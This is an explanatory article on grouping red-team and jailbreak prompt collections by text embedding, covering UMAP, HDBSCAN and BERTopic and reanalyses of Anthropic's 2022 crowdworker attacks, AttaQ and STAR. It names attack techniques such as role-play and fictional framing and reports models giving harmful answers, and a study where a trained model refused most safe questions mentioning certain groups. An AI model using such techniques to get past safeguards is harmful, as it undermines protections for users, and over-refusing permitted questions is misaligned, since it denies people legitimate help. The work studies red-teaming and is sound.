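# Clustering collections of red-team and jailbreak prompts by text embedding

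## How attack prompts are turned into clusters

Red-teaming a language model means trying to make it produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. Much of the work is writing jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a safety-trained model to do what it would otherwise refuse. A collection of red-team transcripts or jailbreak prompts is called an attack corpus. Many now hold tens of thousands of items, and some are larger. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, merged twenty public datasets into a corpus of 444,498 distinct attack instructions. Their attacks are prompt injections, a related kind of attack in which planted text overrides the instructions that an application or its user gave the model. Reading a tenth of that corpus at a minute per attack would take about 93 eight-hour days. People who hold such a corpus mostly want to know what kinds of attack it contains and how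 common each kind is. Clustering by text embedding is a shortcut. A program turns each attack into a list of numbers and groups the lists that lie close together, and a person then reads a few attacks from each group.

Organisations collect some attacks by recruiting people to write them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) describes two-hour sessions in which 48 master's students in Rome produced 1,364 conversations, with about three attacking prompts in each. Other attacks come from online communities that swap jailbreak prompts and from the logs of public chatbots. Search programs also write attacks automatically, often by having one language model revise a prompt until another complies.

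Every attack has a topic and a technique. The topic is the harmful thing it asks for, such as drug synthesis or hate speech, and the technique is the way the attacker presents the request to get past refusal. Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has instructions not to give away the ending of a detective novel. One customer asks it to play a librarian reading the last chapter aloud, and another asks for the ending as a crossword clue. These prompts have the same topic but different techniques. A third customer who asks the librarian character for a café's secret soup recipe is using the first customer's technique on a new topic. The shop wouldn't learn from a cluster of "questions about the novel" that it needs to fix how the chatbot handles role-play.

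### From text to vectors

The first step is to decide what counts as one item. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) treated each whole conversation in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public log of a million chatbot conversations, as one document, including both prompts and replies. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead clustered single turns from 18,648 simulated dialogues between language models playing scammer and victim, handling the scammer's turns separately from the victim's.

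Researchers can also split a prompt and cluster its parts. Where the text allowed it, Damianakis and Psounis separated the reusable template of an attack from the particular request it carried, and clustered 4,663 templates. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026), a study of a program that combines harmful requests with attack techniques, reports separate clusterings of the requests and the techniques in the program's successful attacks. One run produced 14 clusters of requests and 9 families of similar, recurring techniques, including fictitious framing, role-play and obfuscation. The unit being clustered affects what the clusters track, so two studies of the same prompts can get different results even if they use the same algorithm.

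An embedding model then converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. Bhandarkar and colleagues used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that outputs 384 numbers for any text. Similar texts get embeddings that are close together, and what counts as similar depends on how the developers trained the model. Damianakis and Psounis point out that a general sentence encoder places text by meaning (its subject, request and domain), which may not match how an attacker built the prompt.

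The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions in which two embeddings point. For embeddings $u$ and $v$ it is

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top of the fraction is 24, each square root on the bottom is 5, and the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling every number in one embedding doesn't change the similarity. Many clustering programs take distances rather than similarities, and the common conversion is one minus the cosine. If the user rescales every embedding to length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two of them equals $2-2\cos(u,v)$, so straight-line distance and cosine rank all pairs in the same order of closeness.

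### Reducing the dimensions

Many pipelines compress the embeddings before grouping them. Grootendorst (2022) explains in *BERTopic* that as the number of dimensions grows, the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour approaches the distance to its farthest one, which makes distance less useful for identifying similar prompts. Pipelines commonly use UMAP, an algorithm that reduces embeddings to a few dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together.

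McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, describe it as building a graph and then drawing it. For each item $i$ the algorithm finds the $k$ nearest neighbours and gives the link to a neighbour at distance $d$ the weight

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the item's nearest neighbour, so that link always has weight 1, and the algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the item's weights add up to $\log_2 k$. Items in crowded and sparse regions therefore have the same total link weight. Each pair can have two weights, one from each item, and UMAP merges weights $a$ and $b$ into $a+b-ab$, so 0.8 and 0.5 become 0.9. In the drawing stage, the items move within the smaller space as linked items attract and randomly sampled others repel, and the forces weaken until the layout settles. Because of the random sampling, the layout differs from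 run to run.

UMAP lets the user set the number of neighbours, the number of dimensions to keep, the minimum spacing between points and the number of training rounds. *Cluster-Aware Dual-Level Test Specification Generation for Large-Scale Automotive Software Requirements* (2026), a study of car software, used a typical configuration that cut 384 dimensions to 15, with 15 neighbours and a minimum spacing of zero. The number of neighbours affects the shape of the result most, with larger values preserving more of the broad layout but less fine detail.

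Small values can also make random noise look like structure. McInnes and colleagues saw this when they ran UMAP at low settings on points scattered uniformly at random in a cube. They compare the effect to people seeing constellations in the stars, and advise particular care with small, noisy samples. Below about 500 items, the shortcuts that make the algorithm fast can also degrade its output. A hand-collected set of jailbreaks can easily be that small.

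### Grouping the vectors

k-means takes the vectors and a number of clusters, $k$, that the user fixes in advance. It starts from $k$ provisional centres and assigns every item to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the mean of its items, reassigns the items, and repeats until the centres barely move. Each round lowers the sum of squared distances between items and their centres. The output is $k$ groups, with every item in exactly one of them, however odd the item. According to scikit-learn's *Clustering*, the guide to these algorithms in a widely used Python library, k-means responds poorly to elongated or irregular groups, and its result depends heavily on the starting centres, so users often run it several times.

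*The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) reports using k-means to cluster harmful prompts about cyberattacks, with $k$ set to 14 to match 14 categories that people had already defined, and presents the result as validating those categories. The number of clusters doesn't support them, because k-means with that setting will return 14 groups from practically any large collection of text. Any support has to come from which prompts were grouped together.

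Agglomerative clustering doesn't require the user to choose the number of clusters in advance. It starts with each item in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one remains. This produces a tree of merges, which the user cuts at a chosen number of clusters or a chosen distance. The user also chooses the linkage, the rule for measuring the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the distance between their closest members, complete linkage uses the distance between their farthest members, and average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs. Ward linkage merges the two clusters that would add least to the spread within clusters. It requires Euclidean (straight-line) distance, and scikit-learn suggests average linkage for other measures.

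A similarity threshold is simpler still. The user chooses a number, the method links every pair of prompts whose similarity is above it, and prompts connected directly or through other prompts form a group. Suppose prompts A and B have a similarity of 0.82, B and C of 0.70, and A and C of 0.55, while a fourth prompt, D, scores below 0.45 with each of the others. At a threshold of 0.75, only A and B are linked, so C and D are each in a group of their own. At 0.65, B and C are also linked, so A, B and C form one group and D remains alone. A and C are now in the same group, although they are not very alike, because both are linked to B.

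Threshold linking produces the same groups as single linkage with its tree cut at the same level. Average linkage at 0.65 would have kept C out, because C's mean similarity to A and B is 0.625. Complete linkage would also have excluded it, because that method uses the lowest similarity, 0.55. The risk of joining unrelated prompts grows with the size of the corpus. Fifty thousand prompts make about 1.25 billion pairs, and a single stray prompt that is similar enough to members of two dense groups can join them even if the groups have little in common.

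HDBSCAN, which Campello, Moulavi and Sander developed, finds dense groups and leaves the remaining points unassigned. Those leftovers are noise points. The documentation of hdbscan, a Python implementation, explains how it deals with bridges. For each item the algorithm finds the core distance, the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, which is small in crowded regions and large in empty ones. It then replaces the distance between any two items $a$ and $b$ with

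$$\max\{\mathrm{core}_k(a),\ \mathrm{core}_k(b),\ d(a,b)\}$$

Items in dense regions keep their distances from one another, while isolated items move farther from everything else, so a lone item between two groups is less likely to link the two.

HDBSCAN in effect lowers a threshold on these new distances, dropping links that exceed it, and records how the collection breaks up. When a fragment smaller than a minimum size splits off, its items drop out of the parent cluster. When both pieces reach the minimum, the algorithm records a true split. It then chooses between parents and their children by persistence, which it measures as stability. A cluster's stability is the sum over its items of $\lambda_p-\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}$, where $\lambda$ is one divided by distance, $\lambda_{\mathrm{birth}}$ is the level at which the cluster appeared, and $\lambda_p$ is the level at which item $p$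 left it. The algorithm keeps a parent if its stability exceeds the total for its children. Different clusters can therefore come from different density levels, which no single threshold allows.

The user doesn't specify the number of clusters, but it depends heavily on the settings, mainly the minimum cluster size and `min_samples`, the $k$ in the core distance. In the hdbscan documentation's example with handwritten digits, raising the minimum size from 15 to 30 merged some clusters, and raising it to 60 left only two, with most points counted as noise. The second change happened largely because `min_samples` defaults to the minimum cluster size. Setting `min_samples` back to 15 restored most of the original clusters, and setting it to 1 assigned nearly every point to a cluster. Another default rules out a single-cluster result, so a user who suspects that a corpus has no real divisions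 must change it. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* reports its values (15 for both settings), which papers should do more often. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, searched a body of papers on the subject and found HDBSCAN in 74% of them and the name of its minimum-size setting in 9%.

Bhandarkar and colleagues dropped noise points to make the remaining topics more coherent, whereas the car-software study reassigned them. Dropping them gives cleaner clusters, but any percentages then describe only the part of the corpus that clustered well.

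### BERTopic and the naming of clusters

BERTopic is the most familiar package of these steps. Grootendorst assembled it from an embedding model, UMAP, HDBSCAN and a formula that picks out keywords for each cluster. The formula adapts TF-IDF, an old way of scoring how characteristic a word is of a document. BERTopic joins all the texts in a cluster $c$ into one long document and scores each word $t$ as

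$$W_{t,c}=\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}\cdot\log\left(1+\frac{A}{\mathrm{tf}_t}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{tf}_{t,c}$ is the number of times the word occurs in the cluster, $\mathrm{tf}_t$ the number of times it occurs in all clusters, and $A$ the average number of words per cluster. Suppose $A$ is 10,000. If "story" occurs 40 times in a cluster and 50 times overall, it scores about 212 with natural logarithms. "Please", with 60 occurrences in the cluster and 3,000 overall, scores about 88. The rarer word wins because nearly all its uses fall in this cluster. The keywords play no part in forming the groups, and a user can recompute them without clustering again. A user can also ask for a smaller number of topics, in which case BERTopic keeps merging the least common topic into the one most like it.

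Two weaknesses of BERTopic, according to Grootendorst, are that it assumes each document has a single topic and that it picks keywords from word counts, even though its embeddings take account of context. The single-topic assumption suits attack corpora poorly, because one prompt may wrap a request in a story, add a persona and disguise the spelling. HDBSCAN can report how strongly an item belongs to each cluster, which helps somewhat, but it still forms the clusters as if each text had one topic.

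Keywords seldom make good cluster names. "Story, character, write" might point to fictional framing or to people who wanted a story, so someone has to read the prompts. Yuan and colleagues inspected their BERTopic clusters by hand and grouped them into larger families according to what each kind of turn did in the conversation. *An Audit and Analysis of LLM-Assisted Health Misinformation Jailbreaks Against LLMs* (2025) used an older method based on word counts rather than embeddings, but named its groups in a similar way. The researchers labelled nine attack types from their keywords and then sorted the prompts by those labels. When a prompt matched several labels, they assigned it the first in a fixed order, so that order affected how large each type looked.

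Other teams give a language model a cluster's keywords, or a sample of its members, and ask for a short label. This is quick, and it may be the only practical way to label hundreds of clusters. Whether a person or a model writes the label, it can fit a few typical members but poorly describe those at the edges of the cluster, and readers of the finished table see only the label.

### Scores and maps

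With no agreed answer to check against, researchers often judge a clustering by its silhouette score, a number from −1 to 1 saying how much closer items lie to their own cluster than to the next nearest. For one item,

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is its mean distance to the other members of its cluster and $b$ its mean distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The score for a whole clustering is the mean over all items. A negative value means that an item lies closer, on average, to some other cluster than to its own.

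The four prompts from the threshold example show how much to trust the silhouette score. If distance is one minus similarity and D has a similarity of exactly 0.40 with each of the others, then in the two-group result A scores 0.475, B 0.60 and C 0.375. D is alone, so by convention it scores 0, and the mean is about 0.36. In the three-group result A scores 0.60 and B 0.40, C and D are each alone and score 0, and the mean is 0.25. The silhouette score is therefore higher for the clustering that put A and C together, largely because the stricter threshold left two prompts on their own. The treatment of noise points also affects the score. A score over only the items that HDBSCAN kept is not comparable with a k-means score over everything, because the HDBSCAN score leaves out the items that are hardest to cluster.

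Studies of attack corpora often print a two-dimensional map with the prompts as coloured dots. The clustering is a separate list that assigns each prompt to a group or to none, and an algorithm may compute it in 15 dimensions, or in the full 384, before anyone draws the map. In the handwritten-digits example, hdbscan grouped the data in all 64 of its dimensions, and the two-dimensional projection only displayed the colours. The axes of a UMAP map have no specific meaning, and McInnes and colleagues consider the minimum spacing, which controls how tightly the dots pack, essentially an aesthetic setting.

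A jailbreak defence paper, hdbscan-free and based on a different projection, shows how far such pictures can shift.

*TERM* (2026) plots jailbreaks by the internal activations of a Llama model, reduced to three dimensions with principal component analysis. Some families of attack formed fairly distinct clumps, while others overlapped with one another or lay close to harmless inputs. The layout also changed depending on which harmless inputs were plotted. The paper therefore treats the plots as qualitative and draws no conclusion from them about whether the families are separate in the original activation space.

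## Crowdworker transcripts: Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic, an AI company, produced the first large corpus of attacks to be mapped this way. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that crowdworkers made on the company's early language models. The closest earlier public collection held about 5,000 conversations. Anthropic released the transcripts in August 2022, and other researchers have clustered them several times since.

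### How Anthropic collected the attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States talked with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. Most came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and 17 from Upwork. The open-ended instructions included a short list of example subjects but no definition of harm. Workers were also asked to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per attack and choose only subjects they could tolerate.

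Before each attack, the worker described the plan in a sentence or two. After each message, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations had one to four exchanges. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

The interface randomly assigned workers to one of four kinds of model without telling them which. The plain model was a general language model with one example conversation placed before the worker's text, which was enough to make it act as an assistant. The prompted model had 14 examples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The rejection-sampling model wrote 16 replies and showed the worker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The scoring model was trained on workers' choices between pairs of replies. Anthropic trained the fourth model with reinforcement learning from human feedback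 (RLHF) to write replies that the scoring model rated highly.

Each kind of model came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The largest prompted model received 17,739 attacks, or 46% of the total, because the researchers needed many comparisons from it to train the scoring model.

Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful. Larger RLHF models were harder to attack, while the other three kinds of model showed no clear trend with size. Models that used rejection sampling were the hardest to attack, although they often stayed harmless by being evasive. These results describe models from 2022 and are now of historical interest.

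### The map

Ganguli and colleagues embedded the transcripts with the 52-billion-parameter prompted model instead of a separate embedding model. Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The researchers averaged each transcript's layer-48 vectors into one vector, then used UMAP to reduce the averaged vectors to two dimensions. Each dot on the resulting map is an attack, and brighter dots are attacks that the worker rated more successful.

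The researchers then inspected the attacks, drew ellipses around groups with a common theme and named them, without running a clustering algorithm. Because they judged the boundaries by eye on a two-dimensional plot, someone else might have drawn more or fewer ellipses. *STAR* (2024), a later red-teaming study, instead used an algorithm to form 20 groups, which reviewers then named.

The average gives equal weight to every token in a transcript, including the assistant's replies. If a worker writes 20 tokens and the assistant answers with 180, the reply makes up 90% of the average. Two transcripts with the same request could therefore appear in different places on the map because the assistant gave instructions in one and refused in the other. A bright patch may partly reflect similarities among compliant answers, as well as a kind of request that tends to work.

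Some groups were predictable, such as attempts to get discriminatory or offensive statements. Others surprised the researchers, including a small group of attacks that tried to subtly draw out misinformation and another about animal abuse. Requests for advice on committing violence looked more successful than attempts to get offensive language.

Another group contained 916 attempts to obtain personal information such as addresses and identity numbers. Anthropic checked some of the addresses the assistant supplied, and they appeared to be invented. Other items, such as social security numbers, were hard to check. Anthropic wrote a pattern-matching filter for personal data and removed the matches before releasing the corpus.

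Nearly all these groups are topics. The subtle misinformation group comes closest to a technique, since the researchers picked it out partly for how the crowdworkers approached the task.

### Tags and ratings by hand

The researchers also had people label a sample of 1,000 transcripts, half from the largest prompted model and half from the largest RLHF model. Three reviewers read each transcript and could give it up to two of 20 topic tags. The researchers based the tags on published taxonomies of harm, content-moderation guidelines and a reading of the 100 most harmful conversations in the corpus.

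The most common tags were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour (such as lying or cheating), and bullying. Among these five, attacks seeking non-violent unethical behaviour succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler. Animal abuse was one of the rarer tags, which fits its small group on the map.

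"Other" was also a frequent tag. Ganguli and colleagues concluded that no fixed list was likely to cover everything, even one written after reading the data. This is a good argument for clustering, which can find groups that nobody thought to list. The advantage of tags is that a transcript can have two of them, but only one position on a map.

The tag counts don't describe the whole corpus. Half the sample came from the largest RLHF model, which received only 8% of all attacks.

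Reviewers also rated each attack's success, and they often disagreed. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale among the three reviewers and the worker who made the attack. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's rating. The brightness of each dot on the map shows only the attacker's rating, which reviewers often didn't share.

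### How the collection shaped the groups

About 50 workers wrote about 80% of the attacks, averaging more than 600 each. The remaining workers, around 270 people, averaged fewer than 30. A large group on the map may therefore reflect a way of attacking that many people arrived at independently, or the habits of a few prolific workers.

Ganguli and colleagues found that differences between workers did not explain their results on model type and size. Their test doesn't show whether those differences explain the groups in the map. The released data give each worker an anonymous number, so anyone who clusters the transcripts can count how many people contributed to each cluster. A table of cluster sizes for this corpus should include that count.

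Pay also encouraged workers to finish quickly, because those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 per set of five conversations, however long they took. Some used a template that asked for an insulting word, beginning with a given letter, for a group of people. By changing the letter and the group, a worker could produce many attacks with almost no thought. Near-copies like these readily form their own cluster.

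The corpus also lacks attacks that the researchers knew were possible. In their own informal tests, they had found that the RLHF model would play a malevolent character on request and produce offensive text in that role. They reported that the released data contained none of these "role-play attacks". They also saw no worker ask for harmful code, although the models had been trained partly on Python. They suggested that using specialists or mentioning code in the instructions might have elicited such requests, but they had kept the instructions loose to encourage creativity.

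Clustering can't find a kind of attack that isn't in the data. This corpus consists largely of people asking for harmful things in conversation, and its lack of role-play is a serious gap because role-play is a technique rather than a topic. An analyst with only this map might conclude that attacks differ mainly in topic.

### Clustering the transcripts again

Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, ran BERTopic on all 38,961 transcripts. They embedded the transcripts with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general sentence encoder, reduced the embeddings to five dimensions with UMAP, and set HDBSCAN's minimum cluster size to 150. HDBSCAN grouped the transcripts into 38 topics and left 11,365 (29%) as noise.

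The largest of the 38 topics were racism with 3,484 transcripts, theft with 3,135 and sex with 2,877. The smallest had 152, just above the minimum topic size. That minimum meant a group of 100 similar attacks could not form its own topic, however distinctive it was. A single prolific worker, though, could easily write enough similar attacks to create one. One topic of 172 transcripts consists of requests for offensive terms starting with a given letter, a template that some workers used to save time.

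Workers rated the noise points about as successful as the rest, giving the top rating to 22% of them and to 23% of the transcripts in topics. Discarding the noise points would lose 2,557 top-rated attacks.

The assistant's replies seem to have influenced some topics considerably. One of the largest, with 2,463 transcripts, has keywords such as "assistant sorry", "robot" and "assistant sure". Harandizadeh and colleagues couldn't match it to any of the red-team tags, and filed it under treating a chatbot as a human. The keywords for the violence topic begin with "violence hotline", and those for the poison topic include "poison control". A person asking for help to hurt someone is unlikely to mention a hotline, so these words probably come from the assistant's cautious replies.

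The labels don't always fit either. One topic with the keywords "train dog", "barking" and "puppy" ended up under animal abuse. Some of those conversations may well have been about cruelty, but the keywords don't show it.

In the original map, Ganguli and colleagues counted 916 attempts to obtain personal information. In the new clustering, the BERTopic topic for such attempts held 1,713 transcripts, nearly twice as many, even though Anthropic had filtered personal data out of the release. The two studies used different embeddings and drew cluster boundaries differently.

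Misinformation had a small group of its own on the map, but the transcripts that Harandizadeh and colleagues classed as misinformation were split among topics about Donald Trump, Covid-19, companies, and Russia and Ukraine. The encoder had grouped them by subject, and an attempt to get a false claim about vaccines shares little vocabulary with one about a president.

The researchers checked their topics against human judgement by assigning each topic to one of five broad risk areas and comparing the assignments with tags from Anthropic's reviewers. Only 742 of the released transcripts, about 1.9%, had tags. Agreement was high for malicious uses, for discrimination and hateful content, and for information hazards (leaks of private or dangerous information). It was poor for misinformation and for harms from a person's relationship with a chatbot, and the researchers dropped those two areas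 from the rest of the study.

The three remaining areas partly support the impression that advice on violence was easier to get than offensive language. Workers gave the top rating to 28% of attacks in the malicious-use topics, which cover violence along with theft, drugs and weapons, and to 21% in the discrimination topics. The difference is modest and again depends on the attackers' own ratings.

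The study's main finding was that Anthropic's scoring model scored information hazards as less harmful than the other two areas. In the clustering part of the study, the information-hazard area consists only of one BERTopic topic, the 1,713 attempts to get personal information. The main comparison averaged only attacks with the top rating, and this topic had 309 of them. The researchers also trained a regression model to imitate the scoring model and got the same ordering on a separate set of prompts.

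Other researchers have found far fewer groups in similar material. Chern, Fan and Liu (2024), in *Combating Adversarial Attacks with Multi-Agent Debate*, used k-means to cluster a small sample of opening messages from the corpus. They tried every number of clusters from 1 to 10, measured how much each extra cluster reduced the distances between messages and their cluster centres, and chose four, where the improvement became marginal. This "elbow" method involves some judgement, because the distances tend to keep shrinking as clusters are added and researchers have to decide when the gain is too small to matter.

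Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, used k-means to find ten groups in data from a related Anthropic release, a set of preference data for training assistants to be helpful and harmless. Workers had written the prompts for the harmless part by red-teaming a model, again without a definition of harm. Nine groups were familiar topics, including theft, drugs, privacy and racist language. The tenth, which the researchers labelled "irrelevant", contained questions that would not lead a model to say anything harmful, such as whether time flows only forwards.

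The workers' choice of topics can affect models trained on the data, as well as maps of it. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmless part of the data than in the helpful part. They trained three small, older models on the full dataset and tested them on safe questions that mentioned different groups of people. A version of GPT-2 refused 92% of the safe questions mentioning African Americans and 20% of those mentioning older people. When they removed every training example whose prompt contained an identity term, refusals fell for nearly all the groups they tested.

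*IterAlign* (2024), which describes a method for aligning language models, also uses the original transcripts as one of its red-teaming datasets.

### AttaQ: clustering by question and answer

All the clusterings so far group attacks by their text, with success examined afterwards, if at all. In *Unveiling Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models*, Kour, Zalmanovici and colleagues (2023) wanted clusters that would show where a particular model gives harmful answers, which they called vulnerable regions.

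The IBM researchers first built a set of harmful questions called AttaQ. One part came from Anthropic's transcripts. It is unclear which message in a long conversation caused the harmful response, so they kept only the worker's opening message from highly rated attacks, then selected the 500 that had drawn the worst responses. For another part, they gave a language model a harmful subject and an example question and asked it for more. For the last part, a language model took Wikipedia's list of 94 criminal offences, suggested about eight actions that each crime might involve, and wrote questions that a would-be offender might ask. The researchers removed near-duplicates by cosine similarity and sorted the questions into seven classes, such as violence, deception and substance abuse.

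They put the questions to five models and scored each answer with a publicly available preference model. Scores run from 0 to 1, with lower scores for more harmful answers, and depend on the question as well as the answer. A street address, for instance, scores as more harmful after a request for a chief executive's home than after a request for a nearby restaurant. Scores for different models were only weakly correlated (0.26 at most). Whether a question drew a harmful answer from one model was therefore a poor guide to whether it would from another, which is a reason to look for each model's weak regions separately.

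Kour and colleagues compared four ways of finding them. All four began with embeddings of the questions alone.

*Cluster-and-filter* runs HDBSCAN on the embeddings and keeps the clusters with the lowest median scores. It can miss a small group of failures inside a large cluster. Suppose a model safely handles 80 of 100 questions about fraud but fails on the other 20, which are closely related questions about fake invoices. The cluster's median stays high, so the method doesn't keep the cluster.

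*Filter-and-cluster* reverses the order by first discarding the questions that the model answered safely and then clustering the rest. This finds the fake invoices but hides how often the model answered similar questions safely. If a model fails on 10 of 40 similar questions, the filter removes the 30 it answered safely, and the remaining 10 look like a region where the model always fails.

*Semantic-value fusion* builds the scores into the distance between two questions:

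$$d(e_i,e_j)=d_S(e_i,e_j)+\lambda(h_i+h_j)$$

Here $d_S$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings $e_i$ and $e_j$, $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the harmlessness scores of the two answers, and the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.1 by trial. Take two questions at a cosine distance of 0.10. If both answers score 0.1, the new distance is 0.12. If both score 0.9, it is 0.28. Questions that drew harmful answers stay close together, while those that drew safe answers move apart and tend to become noise points. (The paper's prose describes the effect the other way round, but this is what the formula does.)

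*Homogeneity-preserving clustering* is agglomerative clustering with an extra condition: it merges the two closest clusters only if their scores are alike. The test uses the quantity

$$\Delta=(n_i+n_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(C_i\cup C_j)-n_i\,\mathrm{Var}(C_i)-n_j\,\mathrm{Var}(C_j)$$

where $n_i$ and $n_j$ are the sizes of clusters $C_i$ and $C_j$, and $\mathrm{Var}$ is the variance of the scores in a cluster. If $\Delta$ is 0.01 or more, the algorithm bars the merger. It stops when no permitted pair is closer than 0.2, and treats clusters with fewer than 10 members as outliers. The paper calls its linkage "complete", but the formula is the one for average linkage.

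The test becomes stricter as clusters grow. Two single questions with scores of 0.1 and 0.2 have a $\Delta$ of 0.005 and can merge, but if each were a cluster of ten questions with that same score, $\Delta$ would be 0.05 and they couldn't. The method therefore produces many small clusters.

For each method and model, the researchers took the five clusters with the lowest median scores. They measured how harmful the answers in these clusters were, and used the adjusted Rand index (ARI) to measure how well the clusters matched the seven classes. The ARI is 1 when two groupings of the same items are identical and about 0 when they agree only by chance. In each table cell, the first number is the mean of the five medians, and the second is the ARI. A lower mean indicates the method found regions with more harmful answers.

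| Model | Cluster-and-filter | Filter-and-cluster | Semantic-value fusion | Homogeneity-preserving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-instruct (7B) | 0.45 / 0.18 | 0.31 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.20 | 0.13 / 0.30 |
| Flan-UL2 (20B) | 0.31 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.13 | 0.19 / 0.09 | 0.16 / 0.16 |
| GPT-NeoXT (20B) | 0.56 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.06 | 0.35 / 0.06 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| Falcon (40B) | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.55 / 0.25 | 0.09 / 0.22 | 0.27 / 0.33 |
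| Llama 2 (70B) | 0.74 / 0.18 | 0.67 / 0.06 | 0.79 / 0.04 | 0.58 / 0.24 |

Homogeneity-preserving clustering found the most harmful regions for four of the five models. For Falcon, semantic-value fusion did much better, although its clusters had only about seven questions each. Fusion was erratic and found no clusters in some runs. Cluster-and-filter has the same ARI in every row because it forms clusters without using the answers, so the clusters are identical for every model.

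Kour and colleagues concluded that the homogeneity-preserving method was the best of the four. It had the highest ARI for every model except Flan-UL2. Its silhouette scores were lower than cluster-and-filter's for every model, which they attributed to its many small clusters.

The comparison favours that method for reasons that have little to do with finding real weaknesses. If an algorithm cuts the data into many small clusters with uniform scores, the five lowest-scoring clusters will tend to have very low scores, partly by chance. Each method was also scored on the same answers it had used to find its regions. A better test would be to write new questions that fall inside a region and see whether the model fails on those too.

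The ARI is also hard to interpret. The team trained a classifier on gte-large embeddings to assign questions to the seven classes, then reviewed its labels. The clustering used embeddings from the same model, so some agreement between clusters and classes is built in. The researchers looked for regions because, in their view, a model's weaknesses cut across broad classes of harm, so a very high ARI would be disappointing.

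To name the regions, the researchers picked a central question from each cluster, added others that were as different from it and from one another as possible, and asked a language model for a title. Varied examples should produce a title that covers the whole cluster, but this didn't always work. One region for MPT-instruct received a title about stealing without getting caught, but the paper's examples from it include a fake social-media profile for running scams and a prank to drive a colleague out of a job. A title about deceiving people would have fit better.

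The regions differed between models. Those for MPT-instruct concerned weapons, theft, home invasion, captivity and violence, while those for Llama 2 included hiding drug use, manipulating people, and fraud and bribery. All of them are topics, which is unsurprising because AttaQ consists of plain questions with little disguise.

Applying the homogeneity-preserving method to a large attack corpus would also take a lot of computation. The method needs the distance between every pair of items, which is about 759 million distances for Anthropic's full set of transcripts. The basic version's running time grows with the cube of the number of items, so doubling the corpus makes it take eight times as long. A more careful implementation reduces the growth to slightly more than the square.

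## Later red-team data: the STAR comparison and the 2025 agent competition

Anthropic gave all its workers the same loose instructions, so a map of their attacks can't show how much the instructions shaped those attacks. *STAR*, a study from Google DeepMind, compared its own collection of conversations with others on one map. For its collection, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a proprietary model in January 2024, averaging about 16 turns each. A program used a template to generate separate instructions for each conversation. The instructions specified a rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, they also specified a demographic group to target. Red-teamers chose the subject themselves.

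The other collections were Anthropic's 2022 transcripts, attacks from a three-day public contest at the DEF CON hacking convention in August 2023, and real conversations from 2023 that users of a proprietary system had flagged for undesired behaviour. The researchers took a random sample of up to 4,000 conversations from each. They embedded whole conversations with Gecko, a Google embedding model, and reduced the embeddings to two dimensions with UMAP. They then used Ward clustering to divide the points into 20 groups, few enough for people to inspect. They fixed these settings beforehand so that nobody could choose them to get a flattering result.

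Two reviewers independently named the 20 clusters. They disagreed on two, so a third person reviewed those and the group settled the names by discussion. The table covers 12 clusters, including the three largest for each collection.

| Cluster | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 1,013 | 140 | 45 | 65 |
| Racism | 645 | 75 | 80 | 54 |
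| Medical, wellness | 564 | 139 | 147 | 124 |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 39 | 797 | 35 | 13 |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit | 65 | 613 | 74 | 152 |
| Crime, malicious use | 126 | 564 | 277 | 54 |
| Refusal, AI training | 35 | 128 | 682 | 347 |
| Personal and financial data, celebrities | 7 | 122 | 494 | 24 |
| Passwords and account security, stories | 10 | 9 | 476 | 83 |
| Advice, recommendations | 52 | 20 | 16 | 954 |
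| Image analysis, software | 0 | 1 | 11 | 426 |
| Unable to respond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 168 |
| *All 20 clusters* | *3,976* | *3,767* | *3,883* | *3,165* |

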